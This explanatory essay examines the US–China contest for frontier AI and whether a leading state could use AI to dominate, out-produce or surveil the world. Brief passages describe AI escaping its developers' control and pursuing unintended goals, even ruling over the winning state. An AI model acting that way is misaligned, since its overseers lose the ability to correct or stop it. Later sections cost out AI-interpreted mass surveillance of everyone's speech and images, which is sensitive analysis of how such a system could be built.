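# Competition between nations to build advanced AI first, and the risk of a surveillance regime run by one state's AI

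## The contest to build advanced AI and the outcome that is feared

Countries, chiefly the United States and China, are competing to be the first to have the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Some analysts think that the first state to build AI far more capable than everyone else's could use it to watch the rest of the world, punish conduct it objected to, and keep that power indefinitely. Others doubt that any lead will grow so large, or that a lead in AI would give a country that kind of power. The disagreement matters in practice because people who accept the first view tend to conclude that their own country must hurry.

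Private companies build most of the models. Segal's *The AI Balance of Power*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, compares roughly $3.3 billion of US federal spending on non-defence AI research in fiscal 2025 with more than $109 billion of private American investment in AI in 2024. The historian Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes two races, one among a handful of companies and one between the two superpowers. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from one of the leading American developers, rejects the idea of a race with a finish line after which one side has won for good, and instead describes an ongoing contest for advantage. The distinction matters because the feared outcome requires something very like a finish line.

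### The basic terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. The fear mostly concerns models that nobody has clearly built yet. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI at least as capable as the most competent humans across nearly all cognitive tasks, and superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human at nearly all of them. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2023 survey in which 2,778 experts gave a 50% chance that AI would be able to outperform people on nearly all tasks by 2047. Estimates have since moved much closer, and many people now expect AGI within a decade, while a few hold that it has arrived. Superintelligence remains hypothetical. Segal writes that it could come in three to five years if models keep improving with size, data and computing power as fast as many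 leaders of frontier companies expect, but that other researchers are more sceptical.

The step from AGI to superintelligence might be short. An AI that can do the work of AI researchers improves the next model, which then does the same work better, and the systems may also help to design and mass-produce chips. Researchers call this rapid, self-reinforcing progress an intelligence explosion. Rendall and colleagues think its early stages are arguably already visible in the use of AI coding agents in AI engineering. They also report the main doubt, which is that even brilliant ideas must still pass through procurement, production and everyday practice.

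Loss of control means that advanced AI pursues goals its developers did not intend, and they cannot stop it. This could affect everyone, whichever country builds it first.

Compute and distillation both affect how far one country's models lead another's. Compute is the processing power used to train and run AI, which comes chiefly from advanced chips in data centres. Distillation lets a follower copy part of a leader's capability. As the think tank CNAS (2026) explains, a developer sends one model prompts chosen to target particular skills, then trains another model on the responses. Companies legitimately use distillation to make smaller versions of their own models, but using it on a competitor's model without permission is disputed.

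### Where the United States and China stand

American developers lead by more than half a year on the usual measures. Epoch AI, a research institute that combines many test results into one index, finds that every frontier model since 2023 has come from the United States. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to fourteen months. The US government's evaluator, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), gets similar numbers. According to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*, CAISI tested a leading Chinese model in April 2026 and placed it about eight months behind. In July, CAISI (2026) judged GLM-5.2, released in June by the Beijing company Z.ai, to be about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 of December 2025.

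Other sources report near parity. *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (Caixin Global, 2026) cites Stanford's annual AI Index, which puts the gap between the top models at 2.7%. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state-run China Daily, gave a gap of around 3% in October and called it the lowest on record. These figures can be consistent with the estimates in months. On Epoch AI's index, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 144.6 and GPT-5.2 scored 152.0, a difference of about 5%, and both came out in December 2025. But DeepSeek's model also scored below OpenAI's o3, which scored 146.8 and came out more than seven months earlier, in April 2025. Because a small percentage gap can correspond to a long delay, months are the better unit for comparing who will reach a dangerous capability first.

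Measuring the gap in months is also imprecise. Companies release models in jumps, so two models almost never have equal scores. The pseudonymous blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, points out that an analyst has to pick the nearest leading model above the follower's score, or the nearest one below, or fit smooth lines to the data, and that the result depends on this choice. Release dates also understate the gap, because American companies often keep their best models in-house for months while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds about two months to Epoch AI's seven-month estimate for this reason. Some of the shorter estimates measure a different gap. Epoch AI's four-month figure for 2026, for example, compares open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed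 ones, regardless of country.

The gap between Chinese and American models also varies by skill. Kimi K3, from the Beijing startup Moonshot AI, ranked third in the world on a general index of model intelligence in July 2026 and fell to ninth by September (The Korea Times, *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US*, 2026). It did much worse when CAISI and its British counterpart tested it on cyberattack tasks, scoring 32.2% overall against an average of 76.2% for the top American models (Shen, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026). A government that wanted to break into other countries' networks would care more about the cyberattack scores than the general ranking.

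In March, USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), a paper from the commission that advises the US Congress on China, described a narrow American lead that had shrunk dramatically during 2025. By late 2026, reports suggested that the lead was growing. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* cites an Epoch comparison that puts Z.ai's GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and suggests that the gap could reach nine months. It also gives scores of 65 for the best American model and 47 for the best Chinese one on the Artificial Analysis index. The company behind the index had just changed its method, which may account for part of the difference.

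The American lead in compute is far larger, though its size depends on whose chips are counted. Segal gives the United States about 75% of the world's performance in clusters of AI chips and China 15%, as of May 2025. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* uses the same five-to-one ratio. ChinaTalk cites an estimate from IFP, a Washington think tank, that the top American labs have roughly 16 times the compute of the Chinese labs, even counting what the Chinese labs rent abroad. The two ratios can both be right, since a country's chips serve many companies and many purposes besides frontier AI. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times more on compute in 2025 than the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) combined. The technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, cited in eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*, has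 put the American labs' advantage at ten to a hundred times.

A sixteenfold advantage in compute gives the United States a lead of only seven months, partly because each step up in capability takes a multiple of the compute that the last one took. From past trends, IFP estimates that such an advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months, and that distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one, reduces the lead by about six and a half months. ChinaTalk suspects that the follower gains more than this, because it can also buy the same training data later for less, copy techniques that others have proven, and sometimes steal. ChinaTalk concedes that the evidence behind the distillation estimate is scarce, and several leading Chinese labs deny that they owe their progress to distillation. Three US agencies, including the FBI, said in September 2026 that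 Chinese developers had extracted capabilities from American models in this way. If the estimate is even roughly right, China is seven months behind with an American leader to follow, and would be further behind without one.

American export controls restrict China's access to the most advanced AI chips and to the machines that make them. So far they have made computing power much more expensive for Chinese AI companies but have not shut them out. Anthropic, which competes with the Chinese labs and lobbies for stricter controls, cites an analysis that puts Huawei's output of computing power at just 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Chinese companies have got around the controls by smuggling chips and by renting them from data centres elsewhere in Asia. Tom's Hardware reports that the US Commerce Department has now tightened the rules on such renting, that data centres in the region have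 spare capacity as a result, and that Zhipu has allegedly delayed releases because it lacks chips. DeepSeek is trying to switch to Huawei's chips. AI Futures Project tentatively estimates that the controls make Chinese companies pay about 60% more for each unit of compute, but still expects China to be only three to six months behind.

### The feared outcome in five premises

Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, give the fear its general form under the name "dominance doctrine": the first actor to develop sufficiently advanced AI gains overwhelming power over all others. Among the writers they quote are Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors, who warn that AI-driven surveillance might make possible an "unshakable totalitarian regime". A worldwide version of that regime takes five premises:

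1. One state gains a large lead in AI and keeps it.
2. The lead gives that state power that others cannot resist.
3. The state can monitor people in other countries, and does.
4. It can punish what it finds, and does.
5. The arrangement lasts.

The first premise depends heavily on the intelligence explosion. As Amadori and colleagues describe the reasoning, once AI systems do most AI research, the country with the best systems also improves them fastest, so even a small lead widens. Without some such mechanism, a seven-month lead would not grow by itself. The second premise is that a country can turn better AI into weapons, cyberattacks and industrial output that rivals cannot match, which theorists call a decisive strategic advantage. People who expect AI to replace a great deal of human labour without overturning the military balance reject this premise, and Amadori and colleagues count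 them as a separate school.

A state with superior force can use monitoring and punishment to govern people. The premise that it would monitor them and the premise that it would punish them each assume that the state is both able and willing to do so, and evidence for one of these assumptions is not evidence for the other. A state that wants to stay ahead permanently also has to find and stop rival AI projects wherever they are, which gives it a motive to watch foreigners even if it has no interest in their opinions.

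Many people infer from the five premises that some state will win this position, that every other state will then live under its rule, and that each state should therefore race to be the winner. American officials often make this argument in terms of time. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* notes that the White House calls its AI plan "Winning the Race", and quotes David Sacks, formerly President Trump's chief adviser on AI, who said that with a lead of only six to nine months "every month counts". An official in Beijing who accepts the premises has the same reason to hurry as one in Washington.

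Besides the five premises, the inference also requires that somebody will build such AI in any case, that hurrying improves a country's chance of being first, and that foreign rule would be worse than what the race itself might bring. For Rendall and colleagues, that includes war and loss of control. The inference also leaves open when a country may stop. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how far ahead of China would be far enough, and found that nobody had a clear answer. If the implicit answer is always "further", then by this inference the leader should race just as hard as the follower.

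### Outcomes that resemble it

A state can use AI to watch only its own people. Anthropic points to Xinjiang, where Chinese security agencies combine facial recognition, biometric data and the surveillance of communications. Even a country with second-rate AI can practise this kind of repression. China has also exported the technology, which Anthropic says has helped autocrats elsewhere to stifle dissent. But a government that buys such a system and uses it on its own citizens is still conducting domestic surveillance. The third premise applies only if the seller can also see the data or watch those citizens in some other way.

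Ordinary great-power dominance leaves other countries able to refuse. The dominant state sets technical standards, sells the systems that others run on, and can cut a customer off, but the others keep their own police, courts and armies and can look for another supplier. Much of what Anthropic writes about a Chinese or an American lead concerns this kind of dominance, because it is about who will shape the rules and norms for AI. The difference between dominance and rule is a matter of degree, and it matters for the second premise, because a weaker state that can still refuse and bear the consequences is not under the feared regime.

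Rule by an AI that no state controls is a different danger. Amadori and colleagues observe that people who expect human extinction or permanent disempowerment largely agree with the dominance doctrine about how fast and how far AI will advance. They disagree about whether the operators of a superintelligence could keep it under control. The dominance doctrine assumes that the operators could. Rendall and colleagues warn that if they could not, the AI might itself end up at the top of the hierarchy, and the state that won the race would be as subject to it as the others.

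## When a lead in AI becomes decisive

The United States already leads China in AI by several months, and this has not let it give orders to China, or even to North Korea. A lead could become large enough to change that, according to the first two premises of the feared outcome. Testing those premises requires distinguishing a lead from three stronger advantages it might turn into.

A lead is the time a follower needs to reach the capability the leader has now. A decisive military advantage is enough superiority to defeat a particular opponent without unacceptable losses. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that superintelligence would give a state this advantage only if it met two conditions. It would have to increase military capability very quickly, because rivals could keep pace with gradual gains. It would also have to defeat nuclear deterrence, the threat to answer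 an attack with nuclear weapons.

The other two terms come from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, he defines a decisive strategic advantage as technological and other advantages sufficient for "complete world domination" (quoted in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025, *Against racing to AGI*). A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. In the wording Amadori and colleagues quote, this agency can also prevent threats to its supremacy and effectively controls the major features of its domain.

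Each of these can exist without the next. The United States has a lead over China today but could not defeat it without risking American cities. In early 1991, the American-led coalition had a decisive military advantage over Iraq, but the United States could not have dominated the world because the Soviet Union still had thousands of nuclear weapons. A government that could conquer everyone but left them alone would have a decisive strategic advantage without creating a singleton. A singleton could also arise without conquest if countries agreed to form a world government.

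An outcome far short of world domination would be enough to frighten a rival. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a paper about how China might react to American superintelligence, treats China as "near-totally disempowered" if the Communist Party loses power or if China stops being a great power. China could stop being a great power with its borders, government and missiles all intact. People who claim that AI will be decisive may mean any of these outcomes, so it helps to ask which one.

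### What a lead in months is worth

Suppose AI capacity, however one measures it, doubles every D months for everybody, and the follower is L months behind the leader. The follower now has what the leader had L months ago. Since then the leader's capacity has doubled L/D times, so the leader has 2^(L/D) times as much as the follower.

| Doubling time | 3-month lead | 6-month lead | 12-month lead |
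|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.2 times | 1.4 times | 2 times |
| 4 months | 1.7 times | 2.8 times | 8 times |
| 1 month | 8 times | 64 times | 4,096 times |

If doubling is steady, a fixed lead in time keeps the ratio between leader and follower constant. With a doubling time of four months, a six-month lead means a ratio of 2.8 both this year and in ten years. The ratio grows only if doubling speeds up or the follower falls further behind in time. *The staggering welfare consequences of catch up growth*, an Effective Altruism Forum post about rich and poor countries, compares the effect of acceleration to the Tour de France. When the riders reach a downhill stretch, the distance between them grows, even if they pedal equally hard and the gap in seconds stays the same.

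Nobody measures AI capacity directly, but one rough guide is the length of the tasks AI models can complete, measured in human working time. Amadori and colleagues cite an estimate by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, that this length had been doubling every seven months up to early 2025. METR's January 2026 update, *Time Horizon 1.1*, put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. At that pace, a model six months ahead of its rivals could complete tasks about four times as long, though this would not make its owner four times as powerful.

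A country's power depends on what it can do with its AI, which the ratio of the leader's AI capacity to the follower's doesn't measure. Some military problems might need only slightly better AI than the follower has, while others might remain unsolved with a thousand times as much. Different parts of an economy also double at different rates. If a country's software doubles every month and its factories double every year, a six-month head start gives it 64 times the AI capacity but only 1.4 times the factories. The ratio also doesn't show how long the leader can exploit a particular capability before the follower has it too, which is six months if the lead is six months.

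### How an intelligence explosion could widen a small gap

In an intelligence explosion, the leader would reach each faster stage of progress before its rivals, so a gap of months could keep widening. Amadori and colleagues add that a shortage of compute or energy might not slow the leader for long, because its AI could help relieve it.

In an early pitch to investors, which Amadori and colleagues quote, Anthropic predicted that companies training the best models of 2025 and 2026 would get too far ahead for anyone to catch up in later cycles. Chinese developers were still only months behind in the autumn of 2026, but this is weak evidence against the prediction, because Anthropic was predicting what would happen with later models.

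AI research may also get harder as it advances, so whether a lead grows depends on whether AI improves faster than the problems get harder. As an invented example, suppose that each generation of AI does research twice as fast as the last, and that the first takes 12 months to build. If each new generation needs one and a half times as much research as the one before, the second takes nine months, the third just under seven, and the eighth less than two. A developer six months behind is half a generation behind when the leader finishes the first generation and nearly three generations behind when it finishes the eighth. If each generation instead needs three times as much research, the second takes 18 months and the third 27, and by the end of the third the same six-month gap is less than a quarter of a generation.

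Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite Miles Brundage and Grace Werner, who point to diminishing returns from adding compute and data. If returns diminish, pushing the frontier forward is harder than catching up with it. The philosopher David Thorstad is sceptical of an intelligence explosion, and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Tom Davidson have replied to him. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's own answer is that AI might find more efficient ways to train AI, and that these gains may not depend on more compute or data. They leave the question open, which seems right because nobody has yet measured how quickly research gets harder when AI does most of it.

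They also doubt that being one step ahead would be enough. Advocates of racing seem to imagine that at some level of capability, AI will defeat anyone whose AI is one level lower. But a country might need to be at level 30 while its rivals were at level 15. Very advanced AI might overwhelm a country that had only today's models and still fail against a country slightly behind.

This objection would not hold if a fast enough intelligence explosion created a lead of fifteen levels in a few months. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that a country has a decisive strategic advantage only if it stays in control of its AI, and that such rapid development makes losing control more likely. Even an AI that stayed under control in other respects might refuse to help its country disempower other nations. Delaney, in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, suggests that such a refusal by a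 superintelligence would be a strong safeguard.

### Whether one country could outgrow the rest

A country could also pull ahead economically. Tom Davidson's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025) considers whether the leader in AI could come to produce more than 99% of the world's output without attacking anyone. In recent history, countries have doubled their output roughly every 30 years. When two countries grow at the same steady rate, the ratio between their economies stays constant. But if AI and robots can do all the work, a country can spend its output on more of them, which increases its output further. Growth could then speed up as the economy gets bigger.

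Davidson illustrates this with the equation Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is a country's output at the start, t is time and k is a constant. A country's growth rate is proportional to its output, so an economy twice as large grows at twice the rate. Suppose one country starts with an output of 2 and initially grows at 4% a year, while another starts with 1 and initially grows at 2%. The larger economy is six times the size of the smaller after 20 years and 26 times after 24. The equation gives the larger economy infinite output in year 25, so it must stop being accurate before then, but by that time the smaller country may be unable to catch up.

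Trade complicates this, because countries that trade freely grow as one economy. The United States produces about 25% of the world's output, so the countries that produce the other 75% could form a bloc and outgrow it. To outgrow everyone else, a country or bloc needs more than half of world output. The United States and its allies together already have more than half, and Davidson thinks the United States could plausibly get there alone. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would take the American share to about 70%.

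But no country makes everything it needs. The supply chain for advanced chips runs through many countries, and if the United States cut itself off, it would have to recreate the work of firms such as ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-making machines. Davidson accepts that the break would be expensive, and imagines every country's output falling to a third. The United States would still have more than half of the remaining world output, and if economies were doubling every year or faster, it would soon recover. It could also separate gradually, or use the threat of separation to get favourable terms.

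For one country to make up the vast majority of the world economy this way, output would eventually have to double every couple of years. Davidson notes that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth significantly. In a RAND model covering 2025 to 2045, embracing AI agents could make the economy grow 3.8 percentage points faster. Added to ordinary growth of about 2%, that would double output in roughly 12 years, which would be a historic boom but much too slow for Davidson's scenario.

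The leader might pull away economically even without an intelligence explosion. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) models two competing economies and tracks the gaps between them in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it, and how much hardware they have. Better AI gets used more, which generates data and experience that improve it further, and the profits pay for more hardware. Thousands of simulations with widely varying assumptions produced two patterns. In one, the gap closes because the follower copies the leader's technology or the leader cannot expand its capital quickly enough. In the other, the feedback is strong enough that even a modest lead grows into extreme dominance. The model assumes that AI can perfectly replace human labour and that nobody loses control of it. Sytsma presents the results as a guide to which conditions matter, and they do not establish which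 pattern the real world will follow.

### Copying and theft

Davidson thinks the most convincing objection to his argument is that followers can copy the leader. Japan and China grew faster than the United States for decades by adopting technology that already existed. In AI, even a hint about how a system works can be enough for others to copy it. When OpenAI announced o1, it published a graph showing that the model did better when it used more compute to answer, and Davidson thinks this alone made similar systems much easier to build. Physical products are also hard to protect, because a rival that obtains one robot can take it apart.

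The leader's own companies would probably spread the technology too. The United States might have an abundance of AI workers, but most of the world's factories, machines and human workers are elsewhere. American companies would compete to sell AI that told German workers how to build robots in German factories, and those robots would then build more robots there. To stop this, the American government would have to forbid much profitable trade. Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading country could outgrow the rest, but only with a concerted effort to keep its technology from spreading. He thinks the most likely version is a coalition of the United States and its allies extending today's chip controls to outgrow authoritarian countries. Such a bloc would include many governments, which is different from one state ruling the world.

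A rival can also catch up by stealing the leader's work. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued for an American lead in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He warned that security at American labs was so poor that China could steal their key algorithms or the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. With the weights of an automated AI researcher, China could start its own intelligence explosion and might finish first by taking fewer precautions.

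Others have reached similar conclusions about security. In the essay collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Perry World House, 2025), Brundage cites a RAND finding that the leading companies were years away from reliably stopping sophisticated state attackers. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a five-level scale, where the highest level means a company can withstand a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. They report that most people put AI companies at two or three, and doubt that any quick fix could raise a company to four or five within a few months. These judgements are at least a year old, and companies may have improved since.

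A state that steals a model's weights still needs chips to run it. Brundage expects the compute available for adapting and running AI to be the main limit on states close behind the leader. Given the American advantage in compute, China could have exactly the same model and still run far fewer copies of it. In an intelligence explosion, where the copies do the research, the number of copies might matter as much as the quality of the model. Distillation requires sending prompts to the stronger model, so it does not help a rival if the leader keeps its best systems in-house, as American companies already do for months at a time.

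Espionage may also be too slow to keep rivals level. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* argues that leaks and spying happen at human speed, while an intelligence explosion would be faster. The commenter also expects a country further into the explosion to become much harder to hack. That depends on whether AI helps attackers or defenders more, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum regard as unknown. Theft therefore best helps a rival catch up before an intelligence explosion, when the thief has time to use what it steals. A single theft just before the explosion might prevent one country from being the only one to have an intelligence explosion.

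### Turning better AI into military power

Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to amount to billions of automated scientists and engineers that could compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. He compares the effect to the Gulf War, in which he thinks the coalition was 20 to 30 years ahead in technology. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but the ground war lasted only 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks.

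Aschenbrenner thinks that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be equally decisive. If a century of technological progress happens in a decade, a lead of two or three years roughly equals 20 or 30 years of progress at the old rate. But a lead of seven months then equals only about six years, and armies often fight with equipment much older than that. Aschenbrenner does say that a lead of months could be enough if the intelligence explosion is fast. In that case, the first superintelligent systems might defeat older militaries by hacking them, before anyone had built many new weapons.

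Weapons take time to build. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who studied earlier general-purpose technologies and think it unlikely that a country could quickly turn advances in AI into military dominance. On this view, strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons, such as drones, and progress in robotics has been comparatively slow. James Fearon, a political scientist who also contributed to the Perry World House collection, adds that armed forces have to learn to use new weapons, which involves thousands of decisions by people who want different things.

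Aschenbrenner argues that robots will build robot factories, which will produce millions of missile interceptors and billions of drones. How soon depends on how fast factories can multiply. Forethought estimates that the world's physical capital would take about a year to double after AGI, though Davidson has since said that faster growth is more plausible after an intelligence explosion in software. If doubling takes a year, a seven-month head start gives the leader only 1.5 times as much industry as its rival. A state with a short lead would therefore have to win mostly through software.

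### Whether AI could defeat nuclear deterrence

A country with nuclear weapons can destroy its enemy's cities even after its own army has lost. In an interview with Rodriguez, Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment consider three ways AI might take this ability away. It could find and destroy all the weapons at once, disable the networks that command them, or improve defences against missiles.

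Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence would probably make it possible to destroy a rival's nuclear forces before the rival could use them. Better sensors could locate mobile launchers and even the quietest submarines. Millions of mouse-sized drones could slip across the border and sabotage the weapons. Robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. LawAI is unsure whether he is right, but says that if he is, the first country with AGI would soon be the only one with nuclear weapons and could demand tribute or annex territory.

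Fearon disagrees. A first strike would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stockpiles at nearly the same time. That takes thousands of steps, and nobody can rehearse the whole operation against a real enemy. If an attack needed 1,000 independent steps and each worked 99.9% of the time, all of them would work only 37% of the time. A real plan would have backups that could improve the odds, but Fearon argues that the attacker would not know what the odds were, and a leader who misjudged them could lose several cities.

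The defender can also make an attack harder, often without advanced AI. It can deploy decoys, cut its command systems off from outside networks, and protect radio messages with strong encryption and printed tables of random codes. If submarines became easy to detect in the oceans, it could move them into large lakes, such as Lake Baikal in Russia or Lake Qinghai in China. Even if an attacker disabled the command network, the outage would probably be temporary, and the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government.

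Fearon thinks missile defence is even harder. Missiles can change course unpredictably, and decoys are cheap. Even if the defence became nearly perfect, a rival could smuggle small nuclear devices into the country, perhaps by the same routes as drugs, or hide them off the coast. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that missile defences cannot stop, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defence. Fearon acknowledges that these countermeasures would make the world more dangerous, but they would also make it very hard to disarm a determined nuclear power.

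He draws the same conclusion about economic growth. North Korea has 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet the United States cannot safely invade it and has not been able to make it give up its nuclear weapons. Before such weapons existed, Fearon writes, conflicts between great powers were like wrestling matches, and the stronger side usually won. Now they are more like auctions in which each side bids by running a higher risk of nuclear war, so a weak country can outbid a strong one if it cares more about the outcome. Even a country that produced most of the world's output would face this problem.

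The main weakness in Fearon's case is that defenders may not respond in time. Digging tunnels, building submarines and redesigning command systems can take years, and Fearon accepts that how quickly a state responds depends on its politics and organisations. If an intelligence explosion took a few months, the defender would have to rely on whatever it had already built, so nuclear powers that take the danger seriously would have to start work well before the explosion began.

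A more sweeping reply is that humans cannot judge what a superintelligence could do. Fearon doubts the value of trying to define something that people cannot yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues object that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. They compare people who speculate about whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power to gorillas pondering how humans might defeat them. This is a good reason not to be certain that deterrence would survive, but it gives little reason to expect any particular country to win, because the gorillas could not have predicted the winner either. Fearon also points out that if AI can do almost anything, no system of accountability would be strong enough for people to safely trust even their own government with it.

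On the evidence so far, a lead of months looks unlikely to let one state conquer a well-prepared nuclear power, unless an intelligence explosion is both very fast and controllable. Most countries have no nuclear weapons, though, and Fearon accepts that AI could make conventional forces much better at taking their territory. Nuclear weapons are also a poor defence against lesser intrusions, because a government can credibly threaten nuclear war to prevent an invasion, but hardly to stop a foreign state from reading its citizens' messages or cutting off its banks. A leading state might therefore be able to watch and punish people in countries it could not conquer.

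## What it would take to watch other countries' people

To watch people, a state has to collect data about them, interpret it, and act on what it finds. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a study of Chinese surveillance for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, describes a case from Hangzhou that involved all three steps. According to a police newspaper, the city's system recognised a man on the street as a known fugitive and alerted the police, who arrested him within 17 minutes. A foreign government trying to catch someone in Hangzhou would start without the street cameras, list of fugitives and nearby officers that the city's police had.

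AI makes surveillance data far cheaper to interpret, which is the main reason to think a worldwide surveillance regime could become possible. But global monitoring, the third premise of the feared outcome, also requires a state to collect data in places other governments control. AI helps much less with collection, unless it becomes able to hack other countries' computers on a huge scale.

### Bostrom's high-tech panopticon

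*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) describes a possible form of total surveillance called the "high-tech panopticon", after Jeremy Bentham's eighteenth-century design for a prison in which one guard could see every inmate. Everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in several directions. The tag continuously uploads video and sound, and AI classifies the wearer's activities, hand movements and nearby objects. When something looks suspicious, the system passes the feed to a human officer, who can talk to the wearer, ask for a better view, or send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. People may take the tag off only where other sensors can watch them, which includes most indoor spaces and vehicles.

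Bostrom asks how civilisation could survive if somebody discovered an easy way to destroy a city. If more than one person in a million wanted to do it and punishment could not deter them, the police would have to catch all of them in advance. He thinks surveillance thorough enough to do that may be necessary. He does not judge whether it would be worth the dangers, which include protecting despots from rebellion and leaving people with unpopular beliefs nowhere to hide.

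Bostrom calculates that if the panopticon cost about $140 per person a year, it could cover everyone for less than 1% of world GDP. For eight billion people, that is about $1.1 trillion a year. He uses $140 as an example of an affordable price and does not derive it from the cost of the cameras, networks and officers. He thinks falling prices may soon make the panopticon affordable, and that it might save money by nearly eliminating many kinds of crime. Building it would still take many years.

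In Bostrom's scenario, states watch their own citizens. A government can order people to wear a tag around their necks and arrest those who refuse, so it can easily collect the data. Some governments might decline to set up such a system, perhaps because they value privacy, and Bostrom thinks only strong global governance could compel them to. He adds that a single dominant superpower could in theory impose the scheme on everyone else. Even then, making people wear the tags would require the power to give orders inside each country, which better AI would not by itself supply.

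### The cost of interpretation

For most of history, surveillance has required people to do the watching. In *Machine Surveillance is Being Super-Charged by Large AI Models*, an article for the American Civil Liberties Union, Stanley (2025) asks readers to imagine police officers on every block and in every park and shop, around the clock. The officers would record what each person was wearing and carrying, and who was with them, in a searchable database. Stanley writes that this will not happen with human officers, because nobody wants to pay for them.

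Listening to everyone would be just as impractical. If each person speaks 16,000 words a day, at 150 words a minute, hearing one person's day would take about an hour and three-quarters, so a listener working an eight-hour shift could cover four or five people. Covering the whole world would take nearly two billion listeners.

A language model could do the same work for very little money. Models read text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. If three words make four tokens, eight billion people speaking 16,000 words a day produce about 170 trillion tokens. At $0.10 per million tokens, a price for a small model rather than a frontier one, reading all of this would cost about $17 million a day, or $6 billion a year, which is 78 cents per person. These inputs are all rough assumptions, but the conclusion would hold even if they were badly wrong. At a hundred times the price, it would cost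 about $620 billion a year, still only a little over half the cost of Bostrom's panopticon.

Images cost more to process. The table is based on assumptions of 250 tokens per image and 16 hours of images per person per day.

| Price per million tokens | All speech | One image a minute | One image a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | $6 billion a year | $70 billion | $4.2 trillion |
| $1 | $62 billion | $700 billion | $42 trillion |
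| $10 | $620 billion | $7 trillion | $420 trillion |

Analyzing continuous video would be too expensive at any of these prices, so a real system would use simpler software to discard most of the footage and send only unusual scenes to a better model. Chinese companies already sort material like this for censorship. According to Ryan and colleagues, Baidu's platform separates high-risk items from standard ones and leaves satire, coded speech and anything that depends on context to human reviewers.

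The figures for speech leave out transcription, storage and whatever the model writes about each person. They also assume that the model reads every word only once. Rereading the past year of everybody's speech every day would cost more than $2 trillion a year even at the lowest price, so the model would have to keep short notes on people instead. Storing notes is cheap, and none of these extra costs comes close to the cost of two billion listeners.

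Police forces in China seem to have used AI to save labour in this way. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) found in *AI-tocracy* that local police departments hired fewer people a year after buying facial-recognition AI. A larger share of the new recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol.

### False alarms

Interpreting surveillance data at low cost is of little use if it leads to accusing the wrong people. Suppose one person in 100,000 is a target, such as somebody secretly building a forbidden weapon. That makes 80,000 targets among the world's eight billion people. A test that catches 99% of them finds about 79,000. If it also wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else, it flags about eight million innocent people, so a person it flags has only about a 1% chance of being a target.

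Some governments might accept this. Bostrom expects that if terrorists had just destroyed a few great cities, the public would strongly support imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter. But he is imagining people who want their own government to protect them from mass murder. A foreign state that wanted the same eight million people locked up would probably meet much more resistance.

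A second test of the same quality would greatly reduce false alarms if its errors were independent of the first test's. It would wrongly flag 0.1% of the eight million, or about 8,000 innocent people, and still catch around 78,000 targets. About nine out of ten remaining suspects would be real targets.

Two tests are independent if an innocent person who fails the first is no more likely than anyone else to fail the second. Tests that use the same data are probably not independent. A crime novelist, a weapons researcher and a teenager who makes tasteless jokes might look suspicious to almost any model. If the first test mistranscribes a dialect or confuses two people with the same name, a second test that works from the same transcript will repeat the mistake. Using a different company's model may not help much, because developers train their models on similar text and sometimes on each other's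 outputs. If the second test wrongly flagged 10% of the innocent suspects instead of 0.1%, 800,000 of them would remain, or about ten for every target.

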